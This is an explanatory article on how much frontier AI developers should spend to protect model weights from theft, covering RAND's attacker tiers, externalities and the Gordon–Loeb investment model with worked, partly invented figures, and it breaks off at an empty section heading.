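# How Much Frontier AI Developers Should Spend on Security: Economic Models

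## What model weights are, who would steal them, and who bears the loss

The economics of AI security is the study of how much a company should spend to keep an AI model from being stolen, and who should pay when a theft would harm people outside the company. Most of its tools come from the economics of information security, a field that took shape around 2000. The companies in question are frontier developers, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable models of their time. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, which are stored as a very large file of numbers.

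### The file and its copy

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The model weights are the numbers that set those strengths. During training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

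Using model weights costs far less than producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things a thief would need: computing power to run the model, and its architecture, which is the layout of the network before training. At the time, RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and a thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), describes having a frontier model's weight file as "immediate, deployable capability", because the holder can run and adapt the model without doing any research of its own.

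The copy does fall short of the original in one respect, because it doesn't include the methods behind the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights with these methods, or algorithmic insights, which a rival with enough chips and engineers could apply to successive generations of models. A thief who has only the weights has one model, which will become outdated.

A developer whose weights are stolen still has the original and can keep selling access to it, so the cost of training is a poor measure of the loss. The loss depends on what other people do with the copy and whom that hurts.

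### Theft and paid access

Paying customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back, so the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a request, close an account or fix a fault for every user at once. The developer loses these controls over anyone who holds the weights. The nearest legal comparison is an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the safeguards on such models are easier to remove, their use is hard to monitor, and nobody can recall the weights. Stolen weights would carry the same risks, and the closed models worth stealing are on average more capable than open-weight ones.

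Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, falls between purchase and theft. The imitator queries a proprietary model millions of times and builds a dataset from the replies, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September 2026 three American agencies, including the FBI, accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of doing this to American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The imitator gets a model that resembles the original but does not get its weights, though newspapers often call this theft as well. Distillation also requires different defences, because securing the servers that hold the weights does not stop a customer from querying the model at scale.

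### Who might try

RAND sorts attackers into five tiers by the resources behind a single operation and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse both scales unchanged.

| Tier | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
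| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely to stop most such attempts |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | SL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus the resources of a state | SL4: likely to stop most standard operations |
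| OC5 | The most capable states, on their highest priorities | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations |

The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has also put in place everything in SL1 and SL2. The assurance of protection is weaker at the higher levels. For SL5, RAND offers only a plausible claim of protection, and only against "most" operations.

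These scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who agreed much more closely about the capabilities of the three lower tiers than about those of the two upper ones. The budgets can overstate the cost of a single attack. RAND warns that a state can reuse tools and people it has already paid for, so its marginal cost for one more attack is much lower than the full cost of building the capability. The top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, across all kinds of targets.

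The historical record helps little in judging how likely a theft is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. But RAND's national security interviewees said that most of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore weak evidence of safety, and any figure for the yearly chance of an attempt is a judgement, not a measured frequency.

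Motive narrows the list of likely thieves somewhat. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and, by its own account, hastily written blog post, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer has more chips and lower unit costs and could respond by releasing something better. Selling the model to another state might bring $100 million or more, though Banerjee is unsure of that too, since freely downloadable models are not far behind. The stronger motives are misuse with the safeguards removed and early possession of an unreleased model, especially one that would speed up the thief's own AI research. Some attackers might publish the weights out of conviction. The post offers no data, but its reasoning about cost is sound as far as it goes. If resale is unprofitable, lost customers may be a modest part of the damage, and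 much of the rest falls outside the company.

### Who bears the loss

The private loss is the part of the loss that the developer itself bears. It includes sales lost to a rival that has the stolen model, and the premium the developer could charge for being ahead before a competitor caught up without paying for the research. The developer also pays to investigate the breach and rebuild its systems, and it loses business from customers who no longer trust it with their data. All of these losses eventually reach the developer's accounts, so it has good reason to spend money to avoid them.

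The public bears the losses from misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. A thief could remove those safeguards. The report also describes AI systems that find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, and criminal groups that already use AI in their operations. A hospital that loses its records in an attack run with a stolen model may never have dealt with the developer, but the hospital and its patients bear the loss unless a court or statute shifts it.

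The state loses a national advantage. If a government regards its companies' lead in AI as a source of military or economic strength, a rival that copies the best model immediately erases part of that lead. RAND presents this as a second motive for security, in addition to the commercial one that has always existed. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for public investment in measures "that individual companies cannot justify commercially". Several of these writers work for firms that sell AI security services, and they disclose that their employers could profit from the recommendations. That interest might affect how much spending they want, but the incentive problem they describe does not depend on who profits from solving it.

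The harm to the public and the harm to the state together make up the external loss, which the developer does not bear. It is harder to estimate than the private loss, and people can reasonably disagree about what to include. When one state loses an advantage, another gains it, so the total depends on whose welfare is counted, and a government setting its own policy is unlikely to subtract its rival's gain. If the thief publishes the weights, researchers and small companies get some use out of them, as they do from open-weight models, and that benefit should be subtracted from the loss.

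### Putting numbers on it

Three ideas from economics help determine how much to spend on preventing these harms. An invented example shows how each works. Suppose that the theft of a model would cost its developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, and that the chance of a serious theft attempt in any given year is 30%.

**Expected loss** is the average loss over many imagined repetitions of the same year. The threat probability, t, is the chance that someone makes a serious attempt, here 0.3. Vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the developer doesn't increase its security spending, here 0.5 (another invented figure). The potential loss, L, is t times the loss from a breach. For the developer, that is 0.3 × $10 billion, or $3 billion. The expected loss is vL, which is 0.5 × $3 billion, or $1.5 billion a year.

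Writers do not all define L and v the same way. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on the Gordon–Loeb model, uses L for the whole loss from a breach and includes the chance of an attempt in v. The product of L and v is the same, but taking L from one work and v from the other gives the wrong answer.

Using a single pair of values for v and t is also a simplification, because both vary by attacker. A developer at SL3, for example, might have a low v against criminals but a high one against a foreign intelligence service.

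A risk-neutral decision-maker treats an expected loss of $1.5 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1.5 billion. They care only about the average, so they would pay at most $1 million to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million. This fairly describes an investor with a hundred different holdings, for whom one bad year at one company hardly matters. Risk neutrality suits a developer less well if a single theft could ruin it, and many people would reject it for disasters that kill. Someone who dislikes risk will pay more than the average loss to avoid it.

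A developer can use **marginal reasoning** to decide how much to spend. Its security spending, z, is the additional money it spends on protection in the period, and it should raise z until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the first $200 million cuts v from 0.5 to 0.2. That saves 0.3 × $3 billion, or $900 million, so it is worth spending. A further $500 million cuts v from 0.2 to 0.1 and saves $300 million. This second step loses $200 million, even though the two steps together cost $700 million and save $1.2 billion, so a developer that counts only its own losses should stop after the first. An expected loss of $1.5 billion therefore does not by itself justify spending close to that amount. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) develops this reasoning into a general model of how much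 a firm should spend.

An **externality** is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others who have no say in it and are not compensated, as when a factory pollutes a river. Here the decision is how well to guard the weights. The externality ratio, γ, is the external loss divided by the private loss. In the invented example, it is $90 billion divided by $10 billion, or 9.

The second step, which the developer turned down, would have cut v from 0.2 to 0.1 at a cost of $500 million. It would have saved the developer $300 million and everyone else 0.1 × 0.3 × $90 billion, or $2.7 billion. The total benefit would have been $3 billion, six times the cost. The developer calculated correctly but still rejected the step, because nine-tenths of the benefit would have gone to other people.

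## The Gordon–Loeb model of how much to spend on security

Marginal reasoning works only if the firm knows how much protection each extra dollar buys. The two-step example above used invented figures for this. Gordon and Loeb replace the steps with a smooth curve, the breach function S(z, v), which gives the chance that an attack succeeds after a firm with starting vulnerability v has spent z on security. Most later debate about their model is over the shape of this curve.

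### From the breach function to the stopping point

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S:

- An invulnerable asset stays invulnerable whatever the firm spends, so S(z, 0) = 0.
- If the firm spends nothing extra, the chance of a breach stays where it started, so S(0, v) = v.
- For any v between 0 and 1, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach, but by less than the dollar before it. With enough money the firm can bring the chance as close to zero as it likes, though never all the way.

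They also require the curve to be smooth: neither its slope nor the rate at which the slope changes may jump. (In calculus terms, S has continuous first and second derivatives in z, the first negative and the second positive.)

Even the first dollar has an effect in Gordon and Loeb's model because z is spending on top of what the firm already has. A company with an IT department and a firewall can always buy a few more hours of someone's time. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that real security spending often rises in discrete steps, but they treat the smooth curve as a reasonable first approximation.

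The rest of the model is deliberately simple, with one period, one threat and one risk-neutral firm that can lower v but not t. Attackers do not change their plans in response to the firm's security spending, and Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses.

Spending z lowers the firm's expected loss from vL to S(z, v)L. Subtracting the cost from that saving gives the net benefit:

net benefit = [v − S(z, v)]L − z

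As before, the firm should stop where the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Writing S′ for the slope of S as z increases, that is where

−S′(z, v)L = 1

Economists call this the first-order condition. Because returns diminish, at most one value of z satisfies it, and if one does, it is the best amount to spend. If even the first dollar removes less than a dollar of expected loss, the firm should spend nothing.

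The firm should always spend less than vL, because that is the loss it expected before spending and so the most it can save. Any tighter limit depends on the shape of S.

### Two formulas for the curve

Gordon and Loeb work out two families of breach functions. Class I is

S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1)^β

where α (above 0) and β (at least 1) measure how productive security spending is. Putting this into the first-order condition gives the optimal amount:

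z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

or zero if αβvL is 1 or less.

Gordon and Loeb give an example with β = 1, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000. The first $100,000 of spending halves the chance of a breach, and halving it again takes another $200,000. For a completely vulnerable asset (v = 1), the optimal amount is (√4 − 1)/0.00001, or $100,000. This reduces the expected loss from $400,000 to $200,000, and the spending equals 25% of the original expected loss. At v = 0.5, the optimum is $41,421, or 20.7% of an expected loss of $200,000. (Gordon and Loeb print v = 0.52 beside these figures, but the figures are for v = 0.5.) At v = 0.25 or below, the firm should spend nothing.

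With β = 1, the optimal amount is never more than 25% of the expected loss, whatever the other values are. The share equals (√x − 1)/x, where x = αvL, and it peaks at x = 4. As x rises further, the share falls. If L were $40 million instead of $400,000, with v = 1 and the same α, the optimal amount would rise to $1.9 million, but that is less than 5% of the expected loss.

Class II is

S(z, v) = v^(αz+1)

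and its optimum, where it is worth spending anything, is

z = ln(1/(−αvL ln v))/(α ln v)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies both formulas to the same values, α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, with β = 1 for class I. Percentages are shares of expected loss.

| Vulnerability v | Expected loss vL | Optimal spending, class I | Optimal spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
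| 0.25 | $100,000 | $0 | $23,562 (23.6%) |
| 0.5 | $200,000 | $41,421 (20.7%) | $47,123 (23.6%) |
| 0.9 | $360,000 | $89,737 (24.9%) | $0 |
| 1 | $400,000 | $100,000 (25%) | $0 |

The two formulas give similar answers at v = 0.5 but very different ones at 0.9. Under class II, spending $100,000 turns v into v², which reduces 0.5 to 0.25 but 0.9 only to 0.81 and 0.99 only to 0.98. It is as if the money bought a second set of the existing defences, which would stop few attacks if attackers get past the first set nine times in ten. At v = 0.9, the first dollar reduces expected loss by only 38 cents under class II, compared with $3.60 under class I, so under class II the firm does better to spend nothing. With these values, spending under class II is worthwhile only when v lies between about 0.1 and 0.7.

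Gordon and Loeb illustrate this with a firm trying to sell one of its business units. So many employees and outside contacts know about the plan that watching them all would cost a great deal and achieve little. They conclude that a firm should not automatically direct its spending to where vulnerability is highest. But that advice depends on assuming class II, because under class I optimal spending never falls as v rises.

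In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson objects to how class II behaves when v = 1. S then stays at 1 whatever the firm spends, because 1 raised to any power is 1. Gordon and Loeb avoid the difficulty by applying their third assumption only when v is below 1. Willemson replies that a defender can surely do something about any real threat, even an attack that would otherwise be certain to succeed.

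### Where 37% comes from

For class I, the firm should spend at most (β/(β + 1))^(β+1) of its expected loss. That is 25% when β is 1, about 30% when β is 2 and about 35% when β is 10. As β grows without limit, this maximum approaches 1/e, or 36.8%, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms. For class II, the optimal share of expected loss is ln(x)/x, where x now stands for −αvL ln v. This share peaks at 1/e, when x = e.

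The 1/e bound states that a risk-neutral firm should spend at most 1/e of its expected loss on additional security, provided that its breach function belongs to class I or class II and its new security spending involves no fixed costs. A firm that must pay a fixed sum F before it gets any protection can rationally exceed the bound, because its optimal spending as a share of expected loss rises by F/vL.

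Gordon and Loeb were struck that two such different formulas led to the same number. They left open whether every curve that meets their three assumptions would also lead to it.

### Curves that need more than 37%

Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, assumes that enough money can remove some threats completely. If b is the amount needed, the breach function is v(1 − z/b)^k for spending z below b, and zero from there on. The exponent k controls how quickly the returns diminish.

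With k = 2, v = 0.5, L = $400,000 and b = $200,000, the first dollar removes $2 of expected loss, as in the class I example at v = 0.5. Under class I, the return on the next dollar drops to $1 once the firm has spent $41,421. On Willemson's curve it falls more slowly and reaches $1 only at $100,000, which is 50% of the expected loss. How much to spend therefore depends on how fast returns diminish.

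A curve that reaches zero violates the third assumption, so Willemson replaces its tail with one that approaches zero but never reaches it. The optimal spending doesn't change, because the firm stops spending before it reaches the altered part. For k above 2, the resulting functions satisfy every original condition, and optimal spending under them can be as high as 50% of expected loss.

Willemson gets higher shares by letting k fall towards 1. The optimum can reach 79% of expected loss at k = 1.1 and 95% at k = 1.01. The second derivative of these curves is discontinuous at z = b, and he presents them as a slight relaxation of the model. The relaxation is unnecessary, because the discontinuity is in the part of the curve that his new tail replaces. Replacing that part in the same way gives functions that meet all the original conditions and still have optimal spending close to 100% of expected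 loss. This agrees with Strada and Cimato (2025), who write in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* that the general assumptions guarantee only that optimal spending is below vL.

Returns need not diminish from the start, either. Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who in 2006 used an S-shaped curve on which early spending achieves little, later spending achieves a lot, and returns fall off only after that. One of Hausken's formulas is v/(1 + γ(e^(φz) − 1)), where a small γ makes for a slow start. (This γ has nothing to do with the externality ratio.)

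Suppose, with invented values, that the expected loss is $200,000, γ is 0.01 and φ is 0.00005. The best choice is to spend about $133,000, or 67% of the expected loss, which cuts the expected loss to about $22,500. But the first dollar removes only 10 cents of expected loss, so a firm that tested its budget one dollar at a time would spend nothing. Spending half of the best amount would cost more than it saved. On such a curve, the firm has to compare whole programmes, including doing nothing.

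Security measures that can only be bought in large steps raise the same difficulty. Japan's economy ministry, METI, is preparing a scheme that rates companies' security from three to five stars, with outside certification from four stars up. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, observe that a company facing such a scheme chooses between a few ranks instead of adjusting its spending smoothly. The 1/e bound need not hold for such choices. If the only measure available cost $160,000 and eliminated a $200,000 expected loss, a risk-neutral firm should buy it, even though it would be spending 80% of the expected loss.

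### When the bound does hold

Later work showed that the bound also holds for many breach functions outside classes I and II. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that optimal spending never exceeds 1/e of expected loss if the breach function is log-convex and never rises with spending. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, reached the result independently.

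S is log-convex if its logarithm is a convex function of z. Each extra dollar then removes at most the same *proportion* of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. This condition is stricter than ordinary diminishing returns. Suppose three successive steps of $1 million cut the chance of a breach from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.15, then to 0.05. The reductions get smaller (0.2, 0.15, 0.1), so returns diminish in Gordon and Loeb's sense. But the steps remove 40%, 50% and 67% of the remaining risk, so the curve is not log-convex and the bound may fail.

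In Lelarge's proof, R is the expected loss that remains after the firm has spent the optimal amount z. At that point, one more dollar of spending reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a proportion 1/R of what remains. On a log-convex curve, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion, so spending z dollars shrank the expected loss by a factor of at least e^(z/R). The original expected loss vL is therefore at least R × e^(z/R), and the share z/vL is at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R). That expression is never greater than 1/e, and it equals 1/e only when z equals R, meaning that the firm spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose.

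According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), a smooth curve S is log-convex if S″S/(S′)² is at least 1 everywhere, where S′ and S″ are the first and second derivatives. This ratio is 1 + 1/β for class I and exactly 1 for class II, so both classes are log-convex. Willemson's curves are not, because their ratio is (k − 1)/k, which is always below 1.

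Whether real security spending is log-convex depends on how the measures work together. Lelarge imagines a firm choosing from a list of independent protections, each of which multiplies the chance of a breach by some factor. A sensible firm first buys the protections that cut the most risk per dollar, so the proportional gains shrink as it moves down the list. (He lets the firm buy fractions of a protection, which removes the lumps.)

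Independence is a strong assumption. Encrypting a file does little good if the key sits on an unguarded machine, and guarding the machine does little good if an unencrypted copy is stored elsewhere, but doing both may cut the risk sharply. When measures depend on each other in this way, later ones can remove a growing proportion of the risk, and the 37% limit on spending in Lelarge's theorem no longer applies.

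In *Investing in Cybersecurity*, written with Lei Zhou, Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions are not met.

### What the bound does not mean

Writers often apply the bound without its conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to spending on controls for AI agents, such as human review and automatic cut-offs. It notes that the result rests on "broad assumptions" and that the optimum is often far lower, but it still advises organisations not to spend more than a third of the expected harm and calls spending more "over-insuring". That advice could be badly wrong for controls that work only in combination or that have large fixed costs.

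A more common mistake is to treat 37% as a recommended budget, when it is a ceiling and the right amount is often far below it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an invented appliance maker that adds protection $1 million at a time and stops when the next million would save less than it costs. One of its databases has a potential loss of $100 million and a vulnerability of 0.2, so the expected loss is $20 million. The company spends $4 million on it, or 20% of the expected loss. Another database has the same potential loss but a vulnerability of 0.8, so the expected loss is $80 million. The same rule gives $3 million, or less than 4%, because the example assumes that spending is more effective on the more vulnerable database. A company that budgeted 37% for each would spend about $7 million on the first and $29 million on the second, which is about $26 million more than the rule justifies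 for the second.

The percentage also applies to expected loss, not to the value of the asset. Willemson's introduction mistakenly refers to investments of up to 50% "of the asset value", although his proofs concern expected loss. The difference can be large. Suppose that a breach would cost $4 million and the yearly chance of an attempt is 0.1, which gives the L of $400,000 used earlier. With v = 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000, so the bound is about $73,600 and the class I optimum is $41,421. Taking 37% of the $4 million would instead give almost $1.5 million, more than seven times the expected loss.

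Since z is additional spending, a firm can't check its whole security budget against 37% of the loss it expects with that budget already in place. L covers only the firm's own losses, but Gordon, Loeb and others extended the model in 2015 to include losses to other people.

### Evidence for the breach functions

There is little evidence for either formula. Willemson wrote in 2006 that there was no reason to think that any function in either class matched a real case. The best-known support is a study of Japanese local governments, *Vulnerability and information security investment* (Tanaka, Matsuura and Sudoh, 2005), which *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites as verifying that optimal spending does not always rise with vulnerability. However, how local governments choose to spend does not show how much protection the money buys, because an organisation that spends most on its moderately vulnerable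 systems can be mistaken.

Other work from the same group bears more directly on the curve. Tanaka and Matsuura compared the two classes using data on computer viruses spread by email, and reported that class II fitted better. In his later paper, Willemson calls this evidence "rather remote". Tanaka and Matsuura tested class II only against class I, so some other formula might have fitted better. They also looked at the ratio between the chances of a breach at two levels of spending, and many different curves can produce the same ratio. In *Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment*, Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura (2008) surveyed Japanese companies about viruses and found "only a weak empirical support" for the investment model.

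Liu and colleagues found that technical defences markedly reduced virus incidents when companies combined them with a security policy and staff training. Companies that kept up all three in both 2002 and 2003 had significantly fewer incidents. Lelarge uses independent protections to motivate log-convexity. If these measures strengthen one another, that is a reason to doubt that protections are independent, but the finding falls well short of showing that the curve is not log-convex.

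Gordon and Loeb's three assumptions do not rule out implausible curves. Willemson's later paper gives a function that satisfies all three, yet one unit of spending reduces one asset's vulnerability from 1 to about 0.05 and another's from 0.5 to only 0.25. The asset that started out weaker becomes the safer of the two. To exclude such cases, he proposes a fourth assumption that an asset that starts out more vulnerable than another must remain so when the same amount is spent on each.

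Gordon, Loeb and Zhou returned to the model in a 2026 paper on setting cybersecurity budgets. According to University of Maryland Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), the paper's main addition is practical. It identifies eight obstacles to budgeting, including savings that nobody can see because the attack never happened, extremely uncertain breach probabilities, and the difficulty of measuring what security spending achieves. They recommend that organizations keep revising their estimates of attack probability, potential loss and the productivity of spending as AI changes the threat, and then recalculate the budget.

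The paper also addresses a conflict of interest that Gordon and Loeb set aside in 2002, between a firm's senior managers and its security chief. Finance chiefs often control the budget while security chiefs are held responsible for the results, and the authors suggest tying senior executives' pay to security outcomes. They keep the 37% figure as a benchmark that spending should "generally" not exceed. But a firm that revises its estimates every month can still get the wrong budget if it uses the wrong curve for how breach risk falls as spending rises, and the school's account mentions no new measurements of that curve.

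## Applying the Gordon–Loeb bound to frontier model weights

To apply the Gordon–Loeb model to its weights, a developer needs to estimate the private loss from a theft, the threat probability t, the vulnerability v, and the productivity of security spending, α. Gordon and Loeb warned that there is "no simple procedure" for finding t and v, and the loss and α are hardly easier to estimate for weights.

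The calculations below use the invented example, in which a theft costs the developer $10 billion and t is 0.3, so L is $3 billion. They also use an invented value for α, 1 per $100 million. Under class I with β = 1, the first $100 million of spending therefore halves the chance of a breach.

### The private loss

Training cost is the easiest figure to find. RAND quoted $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. But the developer still has its weights after a theft, so training cost is a better estimate of the thief's savings than of the developer's loss.

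Lost revenue is closer to what Gordon and Loeb had in mind, since they suggest using the present value of profits from lost sales. The developer would have to estimate how many customers would leave. Part of the loss also depends on whether anyone finds out about the hack. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a hack the public never learns about may harm users and national security without directly harming the company's finances or reputation.

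A third approach is to value the lost lead by multiplying the extra monthly profit from being ahead by the number of months the theft takes away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. In 2025, the AI policy researcher Brundage thought that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If a theft wiped out a four-month lead, the developer would have to be earning an extra $2.5 billion a month from that lead to lose $10 billion.

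The choice among these figures can determine whether the developer buys any extra security. The table uses t = 0.3, v = 0.8 and the invented α.

| Private loss | Expected loss | 1/e ceiling | Optimal spending, class I | Optimal spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million (roughly Gemini Ultra's training cost) | $48 million | $18 million | $0 | $0 |
| $2 billion (invented) | $480 million | $177 million | $119 million | $31 million |
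| $10 billion (invented) | $2.4 billion | $883 million | $390 million | $752 million |

In the first row, the first dollar of security saves only 48 cents under class I and 11 cents under class II.

### The threat probability

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public theft of weights as of December 2025, although they mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems. The later incidents described here did not involve a confirmed theft of frontier weights either:

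- In March 2026, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, because of a packaging error.
- The distillation campaigns that American agencies alleged in September targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).
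- In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, a company that supplies AI systems to more than 10,000 customers. As Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, they reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and "other AI-related data".

The distillation campaigns suggest that rivals badly want the models' capabilities. They also suggest that a rival can get some of those capabilities without stealing weights, which could lower t, the probability of an attempted theft. Brundage expects that distillation will sometimes fall short and that attackers will still want the weights when it does.

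The absence of publicly known thefts puts only a loose limit on t, because t could be high and most thefts could stay hidden. Suppose that five developers each face t = 0.3 and v = 0.8 for three years (invented figures again), so that each has a 24% chance of having its weights stolen in any year. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing of none would be less than 2%. If only one theft in ten became public, that chance would be about 69%.

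### Vulnerability and the productivity of spending

The closest thing to an estimate of v comes from RAND's 2024 study, in which experts judged how feasible each attack method was for each of five tiers of attacker. The published scores are rounded averages, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods.

Each score also covers only one method, and an attacker can try several. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of 38, which range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. If an attacker tries ten independent methods, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 40%. With a 15% chance for each method, it is about 80%. A disagreement among experts that looks small for any one method can therefore double v.

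Against the most capable states, v may be close to 1. Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier system and defend it against such a state's top-priority operations. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, finds that AI data centres are not on track to withstand advanced states. Bengio and colleagues say more cautiously that the data centres "may be unable" to do so. These are all verbal judgements, so giving v a specific value, such as 0.8 or 0.97, is guesswork.

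The evidence on α is weaker still. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts which security measures were most cost-effective. They ranked a public hub of trusted tools and guidance first, then specifications for testing defences with simulated attacks, and then playbooks for responding to incidents. The ranking does not measure how much a given sum would lower the chance of theft, and these measures serve the whole industry more than any one developer. Brundage concedes that nobody really knows how quickly the cost of protecting weights would fall with experience.

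As α falls, making security less effective per dollar, the optimal budget first rises, because the developer must buy more security to get enough protection, and then falls to zero. With v = 0.8 and class I, a developer should spend $145 million if the first $10 million halves the chance of a breach, $390 million if halving it takes $100 million, and $549 million if it takes $1 billion. If it takes more than $2.4 billion, the developer should spend nothing, because security would cost more than the expected losses it prevents.

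### The same ceiling, very different budgets

The next table keeps the invented private loss at $10 billion and changes only v.

| Vulnerability v | Expected loss | 1/e ceiling | Optimal spending, class I | Optimal spending, class II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.5 billion | $552 million | $287 million | $338 million |
| 0.8 | $2.4 billion | $883 million | $390 million | $752 million |
| 0.9 | $2.7 billion | $993 million | $420 million | $992 million |
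| 0.95 | $2.85 billion | $1,048 million | $434 million | $740 million |
| 0.97 | $2.91 billion | $1,071 million | $439 million | $0 |

As v rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the class II budget falls from $740 million to zero, while the ceiling rises. None of the evidence above is precise enough to distinguish between those two values.

Knowing the expected loss exactly would not be enough to determine optimal spending. If t were about 0.247 and v were 0.97, instead of 0.3 and 0.8, the expected loss would still be $2.4 billion, the ceiling $883 million and the class I optimum $390 million. But the class II optimum would drop from $752 million to zero, because it depends on v separately and not only on the product of v and L.

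Anyone who quotes the 37% ceiling for model weights should also state the assumed vulnerability and breach function, because the right budget could be close to that ceiling, half of it, or zero.

A developer that can't tell which curve applies still has reason to spend, because spending too little could cost it far more than spending too much. At v = 0.97, spending $439 million when class II is correct leaves the developer about $75 million worse off than spending nothing, while spending nothing when class I is correct costs it about $1.9 billion. The developer should therefore spend the $439 million unless it thinks class I is less than about 4% likely to be correct.

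The zero-spending result is also doubtful because it assumes that new money buys more of the existing defences, whereas a developer can buy a different kind. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them today. If that is right, developers can protect even very vulnerable weights, but they have to buy the protection in large, expensive units.

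### Fixed costs and the single period

Gordon and Loeb defend the assumption that security spending varies smoothly partly by arguing that a firm can undo some of it, for example by dismissing security staff or selling equipment. This argument is reasonable for monitoring and software but weak for a specially designed data centre. Nevo puts the cost of building full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions", and a half-built facility may provide very little of the intended protection.

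These projects also take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls with a target date of 2028 or 2029, starts with facilities, hardware and workforce because developers have to plan them so far ahead. According to IAPS, including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and is sometimes the only option. A developer that waits until its model is valuable enough to steal may be unable to buy the protection in time.

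In Gordon and Loeb's model, all decisions and outcomes happen at once, so it doesn't account for interest or for equipment that lasts for years. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the model to attacks that cluster over time. For model weights, how long the defences last may matter at least as much as whether attacks cluster.

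Suppose that a facility costs $20 billion and cuts v from 0.8 to 0.05 for ten years. With L still at $3 billion, it saves the developer $2.25 billion a year, so judged on one year alone it is a terrible purchase. Spread evenly over ten years, the cost is $2 billion a year, and the facility is worth buying even though this is 83% of the yearly expected loss and far above the 1/e ceiling. With interest at 8%, the cost rises to almost $3 billion a year and the developer should turn it down. The decision depends on the interest rate and the life of the building, neither of which is in the Gordon–Loeb formulas. (Nevo proposes that the government own such facilities, so a developer might not face this exact choice.)

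### More than one attacker

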